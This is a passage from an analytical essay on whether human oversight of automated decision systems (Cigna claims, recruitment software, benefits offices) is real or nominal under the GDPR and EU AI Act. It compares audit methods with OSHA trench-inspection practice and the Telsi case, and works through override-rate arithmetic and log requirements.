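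Article 22 of the GDPR is widely read as calling for a gate, a person who must approve a decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux argue that oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is a different role, which requires someone who is in a position to correct the system and is prepared and able to do so. They add that a compulsory sign-off is still a gate "however routine" it becomes. If Cigna's denials could not go out without a doctor's signature, its doctors were gates, and they may have contributed nothing beyond that signature. A gate therefore needs the same knowledge, information and authority as any other overseer.

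The retailer has the reverse problem. Its overseer checks a daily sample and can stop the software, which may be good oversight under the AI Act. But the software sends every rejection outside that sample without anyone reading it, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. Unless the retailer can rely on an exception and offer the safeguards, it also needs recruiters who decide on each rejection. They would have to read enough of each application to be able to disagree with the software, which again raises the question of how many reviewers the retailer can afford.

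The retailer could reduce the work by letting the software advance applicants but not reject them. For example, the software could put strong applicants straight onto the shortlist, and recruiters would read the rest. The retailer would keep the daily sample either way, because recruiters who read every application can still get into the habit of agreeing with the ranking.

### Old causes and new ones

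Lack of time, knowledge and power makes reviewers a formality, much as it does competent persons, though the employer's part is often easier to see in an office. On a building site, the pressure comes from a deadline that nobody admits to having put first, whereas Cigna's four-minute target was on a dashboard. A lack of knowledge is harder to establish. J.P. Williams told a judge that he had never read the trenching rules, but the Amsterdam court never learned what Uber's risk team knew, and held that against Uber. A lack of power is the hardest to see. Claude Enoch, the labourer in Philadelphia, could not stop the digging without permission. A loan officer may have the authority on paper to override a low score and still expect trouble if the borrower then fails to repay.

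The volume of decisions has no equivalent on a building site. A competent person may inspect one trench several times a day, which is far from one doctor denying 60,000 claims in a month. High volume also multiplies the effect of a single mistake. A software rule that is wrong for 1% of 300,000 claims gets 3,000 of them wrong.

The harm is also harder to see. When a trench wall falls, everyone on the site knows, and an investigator soon arrives. A patient whose claim Cigna wrongly denied receives a bill, and a job applicant whom software wrongly rejected may receive a polite email or nothing. Neither can compare their case with others. The reviewer doesn't learn of the mistake either, so someone who approves every result can believe for years that they are doing the job well.

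Companies also have a legal incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer, which building contractors do not have. Appointing a competent person has never excused an employer from shoring a trench. Under Article 22, a company whose reviewer looks genuine can avoid the restrictions on automated decisions, and on the Amsterdam court's reading it also owes the person affected less of an explanation. Courts could weaken this incentive by presuming that a decision is automated until the company produces records of what its reviewers looked at, how long they took and which results they changed. Uber had the chance to produce such evidence in Amsterdam but described its procedure instead.

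## Inspecting whether an oversight role works

Construction inspectors can check what people tell them against the trench itself, whereas the Amsterdam court in the Uber case had to rely on the company's description of its procedures. An auditor, regulator or board member can inspect the oversight of an AI system in much the same way as a construction inspector. A board can inspect its own overseers now, although regulators cannot enforce Article 26 of the AI Act until December 2027.

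### How OSHA inspectors check a competent person

Trench inspectors follow OSHA's *Compliance Directive for the Excavation Standard, 29 CFR 1926, Subpart P* (2021). They identify the designated competent person and ask what soil is present, how that person tested it and why the protection suits it. They also ask how deep the trench is and how deep it was meant to be, how far from the edge the excavated soil is piled, and how long the person stays on site each day. A useful last question is whether the person thinks somebody else is the competent person.

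The inspector can check many of the answers on the spot by measuring the trench, testing the soil and interviewing a cross-section of the workers. If the competent person claims to have inspected the trench that day and a hazard is plainly visible, the inspector asks why people are still exposed to it. The inspector takes photographs first, because workers often climb out once they know OSHA has arrived.

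Employers do not need to keep written records of daily trench inspections, but OSHA tells its inspectors to consider a citation if the designated person has no authority to remove workers from the trench.

### The Telsi case

OSHA inspector Kenneth Shedden used similar methods in August 2009 at the site of a new temple in Newton, Massachusetts. According to OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Shawn Telsi*, people were working beside vertical walls of earth in an excavation 8 feet deep at one end and 14 feet at the other. Shedden asked a worker who was in charge, and the worker directed him to Shawn Telsi, the general contractor. Everyone else on site agreed. Shedden told Telsi to get the workers out, and Telsi did so at once.

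The next day the crew was back in the excavation, which had not changed. The owner of the foundation company said that Telsi had claimed to have an engineer's report and had told him everything was "okay". Shedden found the problem by returning to the site. Asking who was in charge could not have revealed it, because nobody there was confused about who had authority.

Judge Covette Rooney upheld all the charges from this first inspection, with penalties of $91,200. The evidence included photographs, a laboratory test of the soil, and testimony from three people who had warned Telsi about the walls or the soil piled above them.

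Shedden visited again in February 2010, when the building had a roof. He saw a ramp made of two planks and an open lift shaft, both without guardrails. He testified that these hazards were "very visible", so no competent person could have inspected the site. Rooney, the judge, dismissed this charge and the guardrail charge in 2011, and called the testimony "very sketchy". Shedden could not at first remember the visit, did not recall how far someone could fall from the ramp, and never said he had seen anyone use it. He had apparently taken no photographs.

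The charge failed because OSHA had not proved the hazards, but Rooney did not reject the inference from visible hazards to a missing competent person. In the R. Williams case, Judge Barkley drew a similar inference from much fuller testimony, and it held up on appeal. An auditor who concludes from obviously bad decisions that nobody is overseeing the system should therefore keep copies of those decisions, note when each took effect, and identify the people affected.

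### Six checks for an AI system

An auditor should be wary of a company's description of its own oversight. In March 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reported on its work with more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Many of the employers said that the tools only supported human decisions, but Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* describes ICO evidence suggesting that often no human was meaningfully involved.

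The following checks adapt the construction method to software:

| Check | Working role | Nominal role |
|---|---|---|
| Find the named person | Staff and managers name the same person, who agrees | Answers differ, or a manager produces an organisation chart |
| Ask what would make them stop the system | Gives specific conditions and a real example | "I would raise it with my manager" |
| Watch a shift | Opens the files and sometimes disagrees with the system | Approves results from the summary screen |
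| Sample logged decisions | Approved decisions contain far fewer errors than the system makes | Approved decisions contain about as many errors as the system makes |
| Trace the last three stops or overrides | The result changed for the person affected, and somebody dealt with the cause | Somebody quietly restored the original result, or there is nothing to trace |
| Check the time per case | Difficult cases take longer | Nearly every case takes the same few seconds |

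Before looking for the named person, the auditor needs a list of the AI systems in use. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which Sharma based on assessments of about a dozen organisations, describes meetings where people list three or four obvious systems, and then the human resources team mentions a screening tool it is trying out. At the retailer, the auditor should first ask the recruiters who can stop the software, and then ask their managers. If the recruiters don't know, they won't know who to tell when a result looks wrong.

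The auditor should follow the question about stopping with a harder one, such as what the overseer would do if the head of recruitment objected in December. In construction, eLCOSH's *The first line of defense from cave-ins* advises employers to make clear that the competent person's safety instructions override production instructions. An overseer who has never heard anything similar from management probably has less authority than the job description suggests. The auditor should also ask the overseer to stop a test copy of the software, since some may never have tried.

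People tend to work more carefully when somebody is watching, so a good shift during an auditor's visit is only weak evidence that the role works, while a bad one is strong evidence of a problem. The auditor can compare the observed shift with logs from the weeks before anyone knew about the visit, and can come back unannounced, as Shedden did.

The sample of decisions has to include both good and bad outcomes for the people affected. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that a hiring manager may weigh a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate in the same process is rejected with a click because of a low score. An auditor who looked only at the people hired would see only the careful decisions. The person rereading the sample should not see what the software or the overseer decided.

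An auditor who traces a stop should follow it through to the end. If the retailer's overseer stopped the software in October, the auditor should find out whether recruiters then read the applications, what the provider changed, who allowed the restart, and whether the recruiters heard about any conditions on it.

Average review times can hide cases that the reviewer approved without reading. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 cases in two seconds each and spends ten minutes on each of the other ten. The average is just over a minute, which might look acceptable, but the reviewer has read only a tenth of the cases. The auditor needs the time for each case, and should compare it with how long a competent person takes without seeing the software's answer.

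A board should receive the test results directly. The ICO's *Human review* recommends reporting them to senior management, giving reviewers a manageable caseload, and making sure reviewers can influence senior decisions.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of decisions that an overseer changes. It is easy to put on a board's dashboard, but it depends on both how often the system is wrong and how good the overseer is.

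Suppose a reviewer at the benefits office checks 1,000 decisions, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of the correct decisions. If *E* of the decisions are wrong, the number of overrides is:

0.8 × *E* + 0.02 × (1,000 − *E*)

If the software gets 5% of decisions wrong, *E* is 50, and the reviewer makes 59 overrides, of which 40 are justified and 19 are mistaken. If a better version gets only 0.2% wrong, *E* is 2, and the same reviewer makes about 22 overrides, of which about 20 are mistaken.

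| Reviewer | Wrong decisions before review | Overrides | Justified | Mistaken | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly reverses 2% | 50 | 59 | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| The same reviewer, better software | 2 | 22 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Reverses 59 decisions at random | 50 | 59 | 3 | 56 | 103 |
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2% only because the software changed, but a board that saw the fall might think the reviewer had become careless. The problem is that the reviewer now adds about ten times as many errors as the software makes. A reviewer with these abilities removes more errors than they add only if the software is wrong in more than about 2.4% of cases.

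This comparison counts all errors equally, which may be unfair to the reviewer. Wrongly granting housing benefit costs the office money, but a family wrongly refused it can lose its home, so a few mistaken reversals may be acceptable to prevent wrongful refusals. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they warn that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases.

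The random reviewer in the table has the same override rate as the good one but catches only about three of the 50 errors. An employer that set a target for the override rate would reward both equally.

An auditor can tell a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who approves everything by rereading decisions. Rereading all 59 overrides shows how many were justified, and rereading a random 200 of the approved decisions reveals errors the reviewer missed. Those 200 will contain about two errors for the first reviewer and about ten for the second. If the auditor treats five or more errors as a failure, they will misjudge either reviewer less than one time in twenty, provided they recognise every error. At six minutes each, the 200 decisions take 20 hours to reread.

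This method does not work when errors are very rare. If only two decisions in 1,000 are wrong, a sample of 200 will probably contain no errors even if nobody has reviewed anything, so the auditor has to rely on seeded test cases.

Mistaken overrides can also lead to unnecessary stops. At the retailer, someone who wrongly reverses 2% of correct rejections would reach the limit of three in the weekly sample of 100 in more than a third of weeks, even if the software is wrong only 0.2% of the time. The auditor tracing the last three stops should therefore check whether the errors behind them were real.

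### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that the system has a stop button or that somebody has told the overseer about automation bias. In an empirical test, researchers record whether overseers notice and correct wrong outputs while monitoring the system for a set time.

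A checklist is cheap, and a small firm can complete one without hiring a psychologist, but an auditor can also complete it without learning whether the overseer can do the job. A Purdue University form for evaluating excavation competent persons has yes-or-no boxes for whether someone has training and knowledge in soil analysis and protective systems. An evaluator could tick every box without asking about soil, whereas an OSHA inspector asks the person to describe it.

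Checklists are also easier to produce than tests. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026) worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into guiding questions for providers of recruitment systems, but left empirical evaluation to future work. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued 13 Excel checklists, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

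Empirical tests measure the outcome the law is meant to achieve, but they require people who can design and interpret experiments. Langer and colleagues add that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after an update or a change of staff. They suggest combining tests with checklists, for instance by running a test when a checklist result is not clear enough.

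Testing a role only when the checklist result is unclear would miss the most worrying cases, because a role that exists only on paper will clearly pass if it is well documented. It would be better to use the checklist to reject systems quickly, such as those with no stop button. Where errors could do serious harm, every role that passes should then be tested.

AESIA's *Vigilancia humana* (2025), a non-binding guide to human oversight, includes a practical test for overseers. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that produces deliberately wrong outputs, and the deployer checks whether its staff notice. In one example, the software proposes an amount of financial aid that does not match a family's income and needs. The official has to spot the mistake and enter the right amount.

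AESIA would allow this mode only in a test environment, to avoid causing real errors. That is safer than adding false cases to live work, but people who know they are in a test will probably check more carefully than usual. The retailer's seeded errors better show how carefully people check during ordinary work.

The deployer should also set the pass mark before the test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

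### What logs can prove

Most of the six checks rely partly on logs. Sharma notes that Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An auditor who comes once a year may find that half the year's records no longer exist.

A complete log can still lack information that the auditor needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers factual questions about AI agents, such as whether a human was able to intervene. The answer depends on whether somebody had the authority to step in at that moment and enough time to do so. A basic log cannot settle this because it records what the system did, when, and whether it had permission.

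Suppose the retailer's log contains the entry "rejected 14:02, approved by user 17". To find out whether user 17 could have prevented the rejection, the auditor also needs to know when the result appeared on user 17's screen, when the email went to the applicant, and whether user 17 had the power to reverse results that day. If the email left one second after the result appeared, the approval was meaningless. A tamper-proof log would not help, because it would only prove that the entry had not been changed.

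When a system has several agents, the log also has to show how their actions are connected. In Janssen's example, one agent may read confidential documents about a business deal and another may send messages to a trading desk. Each action is allowed. The company has a problem only if information from the documents reached the traders, and separate records of the two actions cannot show whether it did.

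Janssen claims only that such details are necessary. A log that contains them may still be incomplete or falsified. Janssen also plans an experiment in which three panels of experts try to answer the same questions from different kinds of record, but has not yet reported results. The argument about basic logs is convincing without the experiment, but it doesn't show how many companies keep such basic logs.

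AESIA recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the human finally did, which lets an auditor find every override. The log should also record whether the reviewer opened the file. A reviewer who never opened it cannot have checked the decision against the evidence, although opening it does not prove that the reviewer read it.

### Whether inspection breeds paperwork

Every inspection gives a company a reason to prepare documents for the next one. Britain's experience with competence checks in construction suggests that this paperwork can become excessive, and the same may happen in AI oversight. AESIA's guide lists 32 documents that a provider and a deployer could produce about human oversight. The list includes manuals describing the forced-error mode but no record of how anyone performed when tested with it, so a company could file all 32 without finding out whether its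 overseer notices mistakes.

The best reply to this objection is that an overseer's performance is harder to fake than paperwork. A manager can write an oversight procedure in an afternoon, but to fake a month of careful review, they would have to invent times, records of opened files, and changed results that match the messages applicants received.

A company can still stage good oversight, especially on the day of a visit, when it can put its best reviewer on the shift and give that person fewer cases than usual. Telsi cleared his excavation as soon as the inspector asked, but the crew was back in it the next day. Unannounced visits and checks of older logs make staging less useful, but they do not rule it out.

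Inspecting performance would take an auditor about four days. Rereading 200 decisions takes 20 hours, and the interviews, the shift and the tracing might add another ten. A large retailer can do that twice a year. The six-person recruitment agency probably cannot, but in a morning its outside reviewer could question the owner, trace three overrides and check the time spent per case.

An inspector can limit the paperwork by using the software's existing records and asking the overseer to write down only what the software cannot record, mainly the reasons for each override or stop. OSHA similarly does not require a competent person to document daily trench inspections. In the Telsi case, the inspector's own records of the February visit lacked a photograph of the ramp, a measurement of the drop, and the name of somebody who had walked across the ramp.
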